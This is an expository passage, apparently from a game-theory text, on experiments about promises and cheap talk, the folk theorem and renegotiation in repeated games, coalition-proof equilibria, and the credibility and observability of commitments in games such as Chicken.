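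In the prisoner's dilemma, most speakers promised to cooperate and then defected. In Charness's table, 7 of 71, or about 10 per cent, kept the promise, though his text gives the figure as 12 per cent. Listeners cooperated after only about one promise in twelve. So putting the promises in writing can't be the only reason the students in the stag hunts kept them.

Aumann expected hare hunters to promise the stag, and most of them did. When the message came first, speakers hunted hares 30 times and had announced the stag in 19 of these cases. When the action came first, they hunted hares 95 times and announced the stag in 63. Hare hunters therefore lied about two thirds of the time in both treatments. But speakers hunted hares 53 per cent of the time when the action came first, compared with 9 per cent when the message came first, which supports Farrell's reply.

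The evidence on the order of decisions comes from only six groups of six students. Two groups chose stag almost every time, two soon chose only hare, and two continued to choose a mix of both. If we count each group as one observation, the action-first treatment differs significantly from the message-first treatment, but not from the treatment without messages.

### Why did Manchester and Barcelona differ?

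In Manchester, 18.5 per cent of pairs reached the efficient outcome after both players made a promise, compared with 86 per cent in Barcelona after only one did. The payoffs can't explain this difference, because Charness got a similar result when 24 of his students played the Manchester version of Aumann's game with a single speaker. All 120 messages announced the risky action, and both players took it 84 per cent of the time.

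The number of speakers may matter. In Cooper's game, two speakers did better than one, but Charness suggests that players may find simultaneous promises harder to interpret when each has a reason to mislead the other. In Manchester, 130 of the 200 pairs agreed on the risky action and most of them still failed, so contradictory messages can't have been the main difficulty. A lone speaker may feel more responsible for what the listener does, though neither experiment measured this.

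Charness also wonders whether people take a handwritten mark more seriously than a message on a screen. The prisoner's dilemma results show that writing isn't enough when people gain by breaking a promise, but it might still be enough in a stag hunt. Alternatively, the students in the two cities may have had different expectations of their opponents, which would tend to be self-fulfilling. The matching could have strengthened this effect in Barcelona. Clark and colleagues' subjects met ten different opponents, while Charness's unknowingly met the same five people repeatedly, so a habit of keeping promises could spread quickly through a group.

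To separate these explanations, an experimenter could keep the payoffs and the matching fixed and run four treatments in each city, combining one or two speakers with messages on paper or on a screen. If the number of speakers is the cause, one promise should work better than two in both media. If the medium is the cause, paper should work better than a screen with either one or two speakers. A difference between the cities in all four treatments would suggest that the students' expectations are the cause. The experimenter could check this by asking listeners how likely they thought the speaker was to keep the promise.

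Clark and colleagues also suggest testing messages that say "I want you to choose" instead of "I intend to choose". These express the same wish but promise nothing. If they worked equally well, the original messages would be helping mainly by drawing attention to the efficient outcome.

### Why keep a promise that costs money?

In a stag hunt, a player who promises to hunt stag and expects to be believed gains by keeping the promise. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) studied promises that cost money to keep. Player A first decides whether to enter a partnership with player B. If A stays out, each gets $5. If A enters, B can either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling leaves B with $10 and gives A $12, unless the die shows a one, in which case A gets nothing. Rolling therefore costs B $4 and gives A $10 on average. If A gets nothing, A can't be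 sure that B refused to roll.

Without messages, 44 per cent of Bs chose to roll. When B could first write a message to A, 67 per cent rolled, and the share of pairs in which A entered and B rolled increased from 20 to 50 per cent. In a version where staying out paid $7, the share of Bs who rolled rose from 25 to 49 per cent when B could send a message. Messages from A to B had no significant effect.

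Across both versions, 38 of the 48 Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 14 of the 43 who could have promised but didn't. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of promising, since people who already planned to roll had more reason to promise. The increases from 44 to 67 per cent and from 25 to 49 per cent are better evidence because the experimenters decided who could send messages.

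Two differences may explain why most people kept a promise that cost them $4, while speakers in Barcelona broke one that would have cost them about 57 pesetas, or 40 cents, to keep. A B who rolls is sure of $10, whereas someone who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma usually met a defector and got 10 points while the defector got 120. The Bs also wrote messages in their own words instead of marking a form.

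*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) cites several experiments in which communication greatly increased cooperation, along with David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of social dilemma experiments from 1958 to 1992. We therefore can't conclude from Charness's result that promises never help in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Guilt or a preference for keeping one's word?

Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results by guilt aversion, a dislike of giving others less than they expected. Let τ be the probability with which B thinks A expects him to roll. A then expects 10τ dollars on average and gets nothing if B doesn't roll. If B's sensitivity to guilt is γ, taking the $14 is worth only 14 − 10γτ to him, and he rolls if

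14 − 10γτ < 10, or γτ > 0.4.

If B thinks A gives him an even chance of rolling (τ = 0.5), he rolls only if γ is above 0.8. If a promise raises τ to 0.8, he rolls if γ is above 0.5. The promise makes A expect more, which makes it more unpleasant for B to disappoint A.

After subjects had made their choices, Charness and Dufwenberg paid them for accurate guesses about what others expected. When Bs could send messages and staying out paid $5, Bs who rolled thought on average that As expected 73 per cent of Bs to roll, while those who didn't roll thought As expected 45 per cent to. Guilt aversion predicts this difference, but the choice could also have shaped the belief, since someone who has decided to roll may assume that others expected it.

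People may instead simply dislike breaking their word. Charness and Dufwenberg argue against this explanation because, for a given guess about A's expectations, Bs who could send messages were no more likely to roll than Bs who could only receive them. But a promise normally changes two things at once: B has given his word, and A expects more. Vanberg designed an experiment with 192 students in Jena to separate them:

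1. Two students exchange messages, and most promise to roll if they get the chance.
2. The computer picks one of them to decide between the same two options as before, now in euros.
3. In half of the pairs, the computer replaces the other student with someone from a different pair.
4. The deciding student learns about the switch and can read the new partner's earlier conversation. The partner never learns of it.

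A partner who has received a promise therefore expects just as much after a switch as without one. If guilt about disappointing expectations is what matters, deciders should treat the new partner as they would have treated the old one. If they care about keeping their own word, they should roll more often for the person they gave it to. Vanberg measured what the deciders thought their partners expected on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures below are for deciders who had promised to roll:

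| Partner | Average expectation the decider attributed to the partner | Share who rolled |
|---|---|---|
| The person they had promised | 0.80 | 73% |
| A new partner with someone else's promise | 0.76 | 54% |
| A new partner with no promise | 0.62 | 52% |

Deciders knew that new partners who had received a promise from someone else were hopeful, but they were hardly more likely to roll for them than for new partners who had received no promise. They rolled much more often for partners to whom they had made a promise themselves, and this was true in each of the six sessions.

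This is strong evidence against the idea that people feel equally guilty about disappointing any expectation, whoever caused it. But people may feel guilty mainly about disappointing expectations they raised themselves, which would also lead them to treat the two partners differently. Vanberg's design therefore doesn't rule out every explanation based on expectations.

In *Why do people keep their promises?*, Schwartz, Spires and Young (2018) varied whether a promise reached the other person. Undelivered promises had no effect, so a private wish to match one's actions to one's words isn't enough. In a second experiment, some promises arrived only after the recipient had decided whether to trust the sender. Senders took these late promises into account, though less than promises that arrived in time. A late promise can't have persuaded the recipient to trust the sender, so people don't keep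 promises only to hold up their side of a bargain. Together with Vanberg's results, this suggests that people feel an obligation to someone who has heard their promise, and that the obligation is stronger if that person could act on the promise.

*Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs* (Heller and Sturrock, 2020) offers an evolutionary reason why people might dislike breaking promises, but only moderately. In its model, two partners choose efforts x and y between 0 and 1, and the first gets a payoff of xy − cx²/2, where c is between 1 and 2. Each partner does best by exerting less effort than the other, so without promises both end up exerting none. The partners can first promise a level of effort, and one who promises s but exerts x loses λ(s − x)²/2, where λ measures how strongly that partner dislikes breaking promises.

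If λ is close to zero, the partners still undercut each other's efforts. If λ is very large, each does almost exactly what was promised, so neither can get more effort out of the other by promising more, and they undercut each other's promises instead. Promises work when λ is between these extremes. For c = 1.2, both partners promise full effort if λ is between about 0.18 and 2.42, and at the upper end each delivers about 92 per cent of it. Heller and Sturrock show that evolution can favour an intermediate level of λ, but they assume that partners can see how much each other dislikes breaking promises, which strangers who exchange a single message may find hard to judge.

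### What do oaths add?

In *Coordination with Communication under Oath* (2015), Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues tested whether a formal promise to be honest makes ordinary promises more reliable. Before subjects entered the laboratory in Paris, a staff member invited each one to sign a "solemn oath" to tell the truth throughout the experiment. Signing was voluntary and had no financial consequences, and 90 per cent signed.

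The receiver then chose between a safe action and relying on the sender, who could first announce a choice:

| Receiver's and sender's payoffs in euros | Sender is unreliable | Sender is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| **Receiver plays safe** | 9.75, 3 | 9.75, 3 |
| **Receiver relies on the sender** | 3, 4.75 | 10, 5 |

A sender never loses by keeping a promise to be reliable. But the receiver can gain only 0.25 by relying on him and may lose 6.75, so she should rely on him only if she is more than 96 per cent sure he will keep his promise.

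When players could send messages, 52.7 per cent of pairs reached the efficient outcome without the oath and 75 per cent with it. With the oath, senders sent a truthful and informative message in 94 per cent of games, up from 76 per cent, and receivers were more willing to rely on them. When the receiver relied on the sender, the sender was reliable in 89 per cent of games without the oath and 97 per cent with it. Relying on the sender therefore paid about 9.22 euros on average without the oath, less than playing safe, and about 9.79 euros with it, very slightly more than playing safe.

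Without messages, the oath didn't raise the share of efficient outcomes, which was 36 per cent with it and 41 per cent without. This suggests that the oath made messages more honest and believable, but didn't make people more cooperative in general. The comparison isn't perfect, because the data without the oath came from an earlier experiment. The senders also had no reason to break their promises, so the experiment didn't test whether an oath would stop someone from breaking a promise for money, as most speakers did in Charness's prisoner's dilemma.

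## Which informal agreements survive repeated play and side deals?

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a player who breaks a promise to cooperate faces no later punishment. If the same two players meet again, the victim can stop cooperating, and the prospect of losing future cooperation may deter broken promises as a fine in a contract would.

Suppose the players repeat the reference game and agree to cooperate until one of them defects, after which both will defect forever. Game theorists call this plan a grim trigger. Let δ be the weight a player gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. This weight reflects both the player's patience and the chance of another round. If a player doesn't mind waiting and there is a 90 per cent chance of another round after each one, δ = 0.9.

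A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, while one who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round. Defecting therefore gains 2 once and loses 2 in each later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

2 ≤ 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ/(1 − δ),

which means δ ≥ 1/2. The same threshold comes from dividing the gain from defecting by the gap between the best and the punishment payoff, (5 − 3)/(5 − 1). It is not very demanding. Two players who toss a coin after each round to decide whether to continue will play only two rounds on average, and that is just enough.

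At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a player who defects loses future cooperation worth 18, nine times the fine that would make cooperating and defecting equally good. This punishment needs no outside enforcer, because a player who expects the other to defect forever does best by defecting too. The plan is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that following it remains optimal for each player at every later point, even after a breach.

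A harsher threat wouldn't help, since a player can always secure 1 by defecting. But at a lower δ, the players can take turns, with one cooperating while the other defects. The player whose turn it is to cooperate gains only 1 by refusing, and by our calculation this arrangement holds from δ = 1/4, though it yields only 2.5 per round on average. Whether this works depends on the payoffs. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives another prisoner's dilemma with a threshold of 1/2, below which the players defect in every round.

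### What if the players know when the game will end?

If both players know that round 100 is the last, neither has any future cooperation to lose in that round, so both defect. Since they will defect in round 100 whatever happens in round 99, they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect from the start. This holds even if the game might end earlier, as long as both know that it can't go beyond round 100.

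Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge that anecdotes and experiments nevertheless suggest that people are likely to cooperate in long games with a known end. One explanation, which they credit to Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, is that each player has a small doubt about what kind of person the other is. Suppose that one player in a hundred always follows the grim trigger, and that everyone else defects from the start. A player who tries cooperating, and stops as soon as the other defects, loses 1 against most opponents. Against the stubborn one, the player gets 3 in each of N rounds, instead of 5 once and 1 afterwards, and so gains 2N − 4. If later rounds count as much as the first, trying is worthwhile when

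0.01 × (2N − 4) > 0.99,

which is true from 52 rounds upwards. Universal defection is then no longer an equilibrium, although 99 per cent of the players are perfectly ordinary.

Fudenberg and Maskin show that the result depends on which kind of odd opponent the players suspect they face. By varying the kind of opponent, an analyst can come close to any outcome possible in the infinitely repeated game, even when the probability of facing such an opponent is tiny.

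### What if the players can't see each other's moves clearly?

So far, each player has seen exactly what the other did. Suppose instead that after each round both see the same unreliable signal. If both cooperated, it wrongly indicates a defection with probability e, and if one of them defected, it fails to show this with probability m. The players defect forever after the first bad signal. By our calculation, the condition for cooperating becomes

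δ ≥ 1/(2 − 2e − m).

With e = 0.1 and m = 0.3, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If 2e + m is 1 or more, the players can't sustain this plan, however patient they are.

False alarms also make cooperation less valuable even when it holds. With δ = 0.9 and e = 0.1, each player's average payoff, with later rounds weighted by δ, is about 2.05 instead of 3. When the alarm goes off, both players can infer that it is false, because neither had a reason to defect. They must carry out the punishment anyway, because either player would defect if they expected alarms to be ignored.

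Players could lose less by punishing for a few rounds instead of forever. However, Fudenberg and Maskin cite work by Radner, Myerson and Maskin showing that, when players can't observe moves directly, results for perfectly patient players may not hold even approximately for very patient ones.

### The folk theorem

Sufficiently patient players can sustain many outcomes besides constant cooperation. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff that the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible, and it is 1 in the reference prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Maskin prove a version of the folk theorem: two players can sustain any average payoffs that some pattern of play can produce, as long as each gets more than their minimax payoff and δ is close enough to 1. The agreement is again a subgame-perfect equilibrium. For three or more players, they add a condition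 that makes it possible to reward players for carrying out a punishment.

For example, Rowena could defect in every second round while Colin always cooperates, so that she averages 4 and he averages 1.5. Colin has a reason to accept this if he expects to get only 1 after any protest. The players can also cooperate in one round out of ten, or never.

Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't select it. We can see the difficulty by letting each player choose only between the grim trigger and permanent defection. With δ = 0.75, their average payoffs are:

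| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Grim trigger | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 3, 3 | 0.75, 2 |
| **Always defect** | 2, 0.75 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt. Each player should choose the grim trigger only if the probability that the other does is above 20 per cent. If δ is 0.55, the required probability rises to about 69 per cent. The grim trigger is risk-dominant only when δ is above 0.6, so between 0.5 and 0.6 cooperation is an equilibrium but a risky one. Checking only that δ exceeds 0.5 is therefore not enough to predict that the players will cooperate.

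The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* cites the folk theorem in rejecting endless repetition and an uncertain end as satisfactory ways around the argument from the last round. This seems too harsh if we only want to know whether cooperation is possible, but fair if we want to predict what the players will do.

### Would the players carry out the punishment?

If the players can talk before the first round, they can presumably also talk after a breach. Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, shows why this matters with a game that two players play exactly twice:

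| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players want to play A in the first round, but each can gain 1 by switching to B. They agree to play B in the second round if both play A in the first, and C otherwise. A player who deviates then loses 2 in the second round, so the agreement holds if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. It can hold even though the players know which round is last, because that round has two equilibria and they can use the worse one as a threat.

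Suppose someone breaks the agreement, and the players talk again before the second round. The breach is in the past, and both would get 3 from B but only 1 from C, so they agree on B. But if they expect this in the first round, the threat of C doesn't deter them, and neither keeps to A. Being able to talk again therefore leaves each player with 3 from B in the first round instead of 4 from A.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, raise the same objection to the grim trigger. After a breach, the grim trigger gives both players 1 per round, even though they could return to cooperation and get 3. Farrell and Maskin argue that players who believe cooperation can last won't give it up just because one of them once cheated.

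Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is worse for both players than another. This excludes the grim trigger, whose continuations include both cooperating forever and defecting forever, because defecting forever is worse for both players.

The definition doesn't exclude punishments that benefit the victim. Suppose Rowena has defected. She can make amends by cooperating for one round while Colin defects, after which both cooperate again. In the reference game, we need to check three things:

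- Rowena gains 2 by defecting and then gets 0 instead of 3 in the next round. She is deterred if 3δ ≥ 2, so δ must be at least 2/3.
- If she refuses to make amends, she gets 1 instead of 0, but has to make amends in the next round instead. She accepts if 3δ ≥ 1.
- Colin gets 5 during the punishment, so he has no wish to cancel it and return to 3.

Rowena would like to call off the punishment, but Colin won't agree. The one-round punishment requires more patience than the grim trigger, but Farrell and Maskin report a proof by van Damme that the possibility of renegotiation needn't raise the patience cooperation requires in the prisoner's dilemma. With suitable punishments, cooperation is weakly renegotiation-proof at every discount factor δ at which it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

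A similar punishment works in Chicken, without amends. Two drivers can agree to swerve in every round and, if one of them breaks the agreement, to have that driver swerve while the other goes straight from then on. The offender gains 1 and then gets 2 instead of 6 in every later round, so δ ≥ 1/5 is enough to sustain the agreement. The victim gets 7 instead of 6 during the punishment and so has no reason to forgive.

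In other games, the requirement limits what players can agree on. Farrell and Maskin calculate that two firms competing on price can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets more than about 32 per cent of it. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) nevertheless proves that in almost all two-player games, sufficiently patient players have at least one weakly renegotiation-proof agreement that is efficient, meaning that no alternative is better for both. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) identifies a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's proof of their general sufficient conditions and repairs the proof by making the conditions slightly stricter. The mistake doesn't affect the punishments above, which we checked directly.

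Defecting in every round is weakly renegotiation-proof too, because that plan has no continuation better than any other. Farrell and Maskin therefore define a strong version, which also excludes any plan with a continuation that is worse for both players than some other weakly renegotiation-proof plan. In the prisoner's dilemma with patient players, this leaves only efficient outcomes, but it doesn't determine how the players divide the gains. In some games, including the price-competition game, no agreement satisfies the strong version when δ is close to 1.

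The objection to the grim trigger is persuasive if the players trust each other as much after a breach as before it, but Colin may doubt a new promise from Rowena when she has just broken the old one. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* treats the proposal to renegotiate as a move in the game. The players' plan can then penalize anyone who proposes cancelling a punishment and reward the player who refuses, so some punishments survive even though both players would be better off without them.

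### When two of three players make a side deal

With three or more players, a smaller group can also make its own deal, which a Nash equilibrium doesn't rule out. In 1959, Aumann proposed a stricter condition called strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group of players, of any size, can deviate together and make all its members better off.

Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, consider strong Nash equilibrium too strong a condition. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection isn't a strong Nash equilibrium, because both players would gain by agreeing to cooperate. But each would then defect, so the condition rules out the game's only Nash equilibrium because of a deal neither player would keep.

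*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) defines a type of equilibrium for games in which players can talk freely but can't bind themselves. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group has a self-enforcing joint deviation that benefits all its members. A group's deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it would gain by a further self-enforcing deviation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a deal to cooperate isn't self-enforcing because either player would gain by breaking it. Mutual defection is therefore coalition-proof.

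Moreno and Wooders give an example with three players, whom we can call Rowena, Colin and Matt. Each shows heads or tails. If all three match, Rowena and Colin win 1 each and Matt loses 2. Otherwise Matt wins 2 and the other two lose 1 each.

Rowena and Colin showing heads while Matt shows tails is a Nash equilibrium, because neither Rowena nor Colin can produce a three-way match alone and Matt already has what he wants. But if Rowena and Colin secretly agree to show tails, all three match and the two of them get 1 each instead of −1. The side deal holds because 1 is the most either can get, and a player who backed out would get −1. Matt would like to respond, but he doesn't know about the deal. The original equilibrium is therefore not coalition-proof.

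A small change to the payoffs would protect the original equilibrium. Suppose Rowena wins 2 whenever she shows a different face from the other two. She now prefers heads if Colin and Matt both show tails. Colin can foresee that she would break the side deal and leave him with −1, so he has nothing to gain from it. The original equilibrium is now coalition-proof, although it still isn't a strong Nash equilibrium.

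In the unmodified game, no Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof. If all three players toss coins independently, Rowena and Colin each have an expected payoff of −1/2, which they can raise to 0 by both showing heads. Moreno and Wooders solve this problem by letting players coordinate their randomisation. Rowena and Colin toss one coin, hide the result from Matt and both show it, while Matt tosses his own. Each player then has an expected payoff of 0, and no group can change its play in a way that benefits all its members.

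### What coalition-proofness assumes about talk

With two players, a Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof if no other Nash equilibrium is better for both. In Aumann's stag hunt, the agreement to hunt the stag is therefore coalition-proof, but the agreement to hunt hares is not, because both hunters would do better by agreeing to hunt the stag instead.

Communication-proofness gave the same result. Aumann's objection applies here too, because the test relies on the assumption that talking would lead each hunter to expect the other to keep the new agreement. This assumption is substantial, since most pairs in the Manchester experiment who agreed on the risky action in Aumann's game failed to carry it out together.

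In some games, the test also allows more than one outcome. In the battle of the sexes, both plans in which the players go to the same event are coalition-proof. So are the two outcomes in Chicken where one driver swerves and the other goes straight.

### Side deals in a repeated game

*Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2019) looks for plans in a repeated game from which no group can profit by deviating jointly at any point, given how everyone will behave afterwards. Groups can make a temporary deal but can't commit to what they will do in later rounds, whereas Aumann's strong equilibrium, applied to a repeated game, lets them commit to a whole plan.

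Under Ali and Liu's condition, permanent mutual defection fails as a punishment because the pair would agree to cooperate for a round instead. The condition assumes that both players keep this temporary deal, although each would be tempted to defect. They also study a version that counts only deals the members would keep, and find that both versions support the same payoffs as the players become very patient.

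Groups are vulnerable if the plan punishes one member and spares the others. In Ali and Liu's example, Ann, Bella and Carol decide each month which two of them will share a room:

| Who shares | Ann | Bella | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bella | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bella and Carol | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ann and Carol | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In a single month, no arrangement is safe. If Ann and Bella share, Bella and Carol would both rather share with each other, and the other two pairs face the same problem. Over many months, Ann and Bella can stay together if everyone expects Bella to be left out after leaving with Carol, because Carol would move in with Ann the next month. Bella would then get 3 for one month and 1 afterwards, instead of 2 throughout, so she stays if δ is at least 1/2. Carol would gain from this punishment, but she can't trigger it alone because Bella must agree to leave with her. The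 payoffs are cyclic, so a similar threat also keeps Ann and Carol together in the new arrangement.

Ali and Liu call the player who takes the punishment a scapegoat. They prove that punishing a scapegoat can support nearly every outcome that patient players could sustain against individual deviations. The exception is when some players' interests are perfectly aligned, because no plan can punish one of those players without punishing the others.

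Secret payments can align the players' interests. Suppose the payoffs in the table are worth money and δ = 0.9. If Bella leaves with Carol, she gains 1 this month and loses 1 in every later month, a net loss of 8 in today's terms. Carol gains 1 this month and 2 in every later month, which is worth 19 today. If Carol secretly pays Bella 10 to leave with her, both come out ahead and the agreement between Ann and Bella fails. If everyone could see the payment, the plan could make the punishment depend on who had paid whom, so that Bella's and Carol's interests would conflict again.

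Ali and Liu find the same contrast in a labour-market model in which firms and workers meet repeatedly. If everyone can see past wages, a wide range of wage agreements can last, including some in which workers keep wages high and others in which firms keep them low. If only the employer and the employee know the wage, repeated play can sustain only outcomes in the core of the game played once.

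## What makes a commitment credible, and what if both sides can commit?

In a game played once, a player can't back up a threat or a promise with the prospect of future dealings, so the other side has to judge whether the player would still want to carry it out when the time came.

### Threats that no one would carry out

Suppose Rowena and Colin play Chicken in sequence, so that Colin sees Rowena's move before he makes his own. He tells her that he will go straight whatever she does. If she believes him, her best response is to swerve, which gives her 2 instead of 0 and gives him 7. These plans form a Nash equilibrium. Colin can't gain by changing his, because Rowena swerves and he never has to carry out his threat to go straight if she does.

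If she did go straight, he would get 0 by crashing and 2 by swerving, so he would swerve. Rowena can work this out in advance, ignore what he said and take the 7 herself. The Nash condition doesn't rule out Colin's plan because it tests the plan only against what Rowena actually does. In 1965, Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter condition, subgame perfection. It requires the players' plans to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning the rest of the game from any given point, treated as a game of its own. In this version of Chicken, only the equilibrium in which Rowena goes straight and Colin swerves meets this condition.

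Promises have a similar problem. In a prisoner's dilemma where Rowena moves first, Colin promises to cooperate if she does. Once she has cooperated, he gets 3 by keeping the promise and 5 by breaking it. She therefore expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so they both defect. Unlike the threat in Chicken, this promise fails even the ordinary Nash condition, because a promise has to be carried out when it works, while a threat does not.

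Colin could solve this by leaving a deposit of more than 2 with someone who will keep it if he defects after Rowena has cooperated. Rowena then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and needs no deposit of her own because Colin will answer a defection with a defection. When they moved simultaneously, both had to face a fine of that size.

### Announcing a move and making one

Colin's deposit changes his payoffs, which his bare promise did not do. Schelling built his theory of bargaining on this difference. He argued that a player can gain by worsening or removing some of their own options, as long as the other side knows about it.

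The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences lists several of Thomas Schelling's methods of commitment. A general burns the bridges behind his troops so that they can't retreat. A politician makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. The owners of a firm send a manager to negotiate who has no authority to concede more. Later economists added investment. A firm that builds an expensive plant with low running costs will want to produce a lot. Its competitors may cut back when they see the plant, so building it can be profitable even if it raises the firm's average costs.

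These methods work only if backing out is impossible or carries a large enough penalty. Suppose a driver in Chicken loses f units of payoff if he swerves. To convince the other driver that he will go straight, he must prefer crashing to swerving, so the crash payoff of 0 must be greater than 2 − f, his payoff from swerving. If f is 3, he goes straight whatever the other driver does. If f is 1.5, he will still swerve to avoid a crash, and a driver who knows this can force him to.

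Now let one driver throw the steering wheel out of the window while the other watches. The other can only choose between 0 and 2, and swerves. The committed driver gets 7, compared with 14/3 in the mixed equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and the other gets 2. Economists call this gain a first-mover advantage. What a single visible commitment achieves depends on the game:

| Game | Best action to commit to | Payoff to the committed player | Payoff to the other |
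|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| **Stag hunt** | Stag | 9 | 9 |
| **Chicken** | Straight | 7 | 2 |
| **Battle of the sexes** | Own favourite | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, committing to cooperate would only let the other player defect safely. In some other games, moving first is a disadvantage. If Rowena wins when two coins match and Colin wins when they don't, whoever shows a coin first loses. Rowena can avoid this by committing to toss her coin instead of choosing a side. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that, apart from special cases with ties, a player who can commit to probabilities in this way does at least as well as in any Nash or correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

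A commitment can also depend on what the other side does. In the Academy's model of deterrence, one country commits to mobilise its army if and only if the other mobilises. With our payoffs for Chicken, the other country would get 0 by mobilising and 6 by refraining, so neither mobilises. Retaliation can deter even if it is uncertain. If it follows with probability r, mobilising has an expected payoff of 7(1 − r), which is no more than 6 when r is at least 1/7.

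Schelling preferred threats that leave something to chance, because the other side may have motives that no threat can overcome. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the other country will mobilise regardless of any threat. A country that threatens to retaliate with certainty then has an expected payoff of 5.4, while one that threatens to retaliate with probability 1/7 has an expected payoff of about 5.57. The second threat deters the same opponents and is less likely to lead to war with those that cannot be deterred.

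When no one can hold a deposit, players can sometimes divide an exchange into small steps so that neither risks much at a time. Schelling suggested this in 1956. According to the Academy, Lockwood and Thomas proved in 2002 that two people paying for something they share can often contribute much more by taking turns than by contributing once. Each threatens to stop raising their contributions if the other stops. They reach the fully efficient level only under strong additional assumptions.

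### What if the other side can't see clearly?

A commitment also has to reach the person it is meant to influence. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of misreading the first move can remove the first mover's advantage. Turocy's worked version of his example has these payoffs, with the leader choosing the row (the names of the actions are ours):

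| | Yield | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| **Bold** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Normal** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the two move simultaneously, Normal is dominant for the leader, so the follower holds and each gets 4. If the leader can visibly commit to Bold, the follower yields and the leader gets 5.

Now suppose the follower sees the wrong move one time in a hundred. If she is certain that the leader will choose Bold, she will treat any sign of Normal as an error and yield anyway. The leader can then choose Normal and get 6. Bold is therefore no longer part of any pure-strategy equilibrium, and the only one left is Normal and Hold, as if the leader had not moved first.

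Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on leaving out mixed strategies. This example also has an equilibrium in which the leader chooses Bold 99 per cent of the time. If the follower sees Normal, it is then equally likely that the leader chose Normal and that she misread Bold. She is indifferent, and yields 49 per cent of the time. If she sees Bold, she always yields. The leader's expected payoff is 4.99, almost as much as with perfect observation.

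The leader must sometimes choose Normal, because otherwise the follower would have no reason to take the signal seriously. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed that an equilibrium with a high probability of Bold exists if the signal is right at least 75 per cent of the time. By our calculation, the leader's expected payoff at exactly 75 per cent is still 4.5. In a third equilibrium, the leader rarely chooses Bold. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the reply to games with more players. In almost all games, when the noise is small, at least one equilibrium is close to a subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise.

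Noise has a different effect in Chicken. Bagwell's general result is that the noisy game has the same pure equilibria as the simultaneous one, and Chicken has two. Rowena's favourite outcome, as the first driver, therefore survives, but so does the one in which Colin goes straight whatever he sees. If he is certain that Rowena will swerve, he dismisses any sign that she is going straight as noise. His threat from the beginning of this section, which subgame perfection excluded, can therefore be part of an equilibrium again when he observes her move imperfectly.

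In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested the argument at Humboldt University with a game much like Bagwell's. The leaders wrote their moves on stickers inside sealed envelopes and drew numbered chips to determine whether the signal on the outside would be true.

| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders choosing Bold, first round | Leaders choosing Bold, last round |
|---|---|---|
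| None, five rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1%, five rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

With 10 per cent noise, most leaders began as Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts, but they became bolder as they learned that followers mostly believed the signal. In the noisy treatments, followers who saw Bold chose Hold only 16 times out of 212. This clearly contradicts the prediction that the advantage disappears, at least for experienced players. It is weaker evidence for the mixed equilibrium, because followers who forgot about the noise would have encouraged the same boldness. Followers' choices after seeing Normal would help to separate the two explanations, but Huck and Müller had few such cases because leaders mostly chose Bold.

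Followers may also choose not to observe the leader's move. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, a small cost of observing it is enough to make commitment worthless in many standard games. A follower who is already sure of the move won't pay to see it, and a leader whom nobody watches has no reason to stick to it. Here too, commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational. It can also do so if followers choose how precise a signal to buy. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds an equilibrium of such contests that fully preserves the value of commitment.

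### What if both sides can commit?

So far, only one player has been able to commit. Suppose that both drivers in Chicken have a steering wheel they can throw out, and that they decide at the same moment. If only one does it, the other sees this and swerves. If both wait, they play the ordinary simultaneous game, and we assume that they play its mixed equilibrium, in which each expects 14/3. (A driver could also commit to swerving, but waiting is always at least as good.) The choice looks like this:

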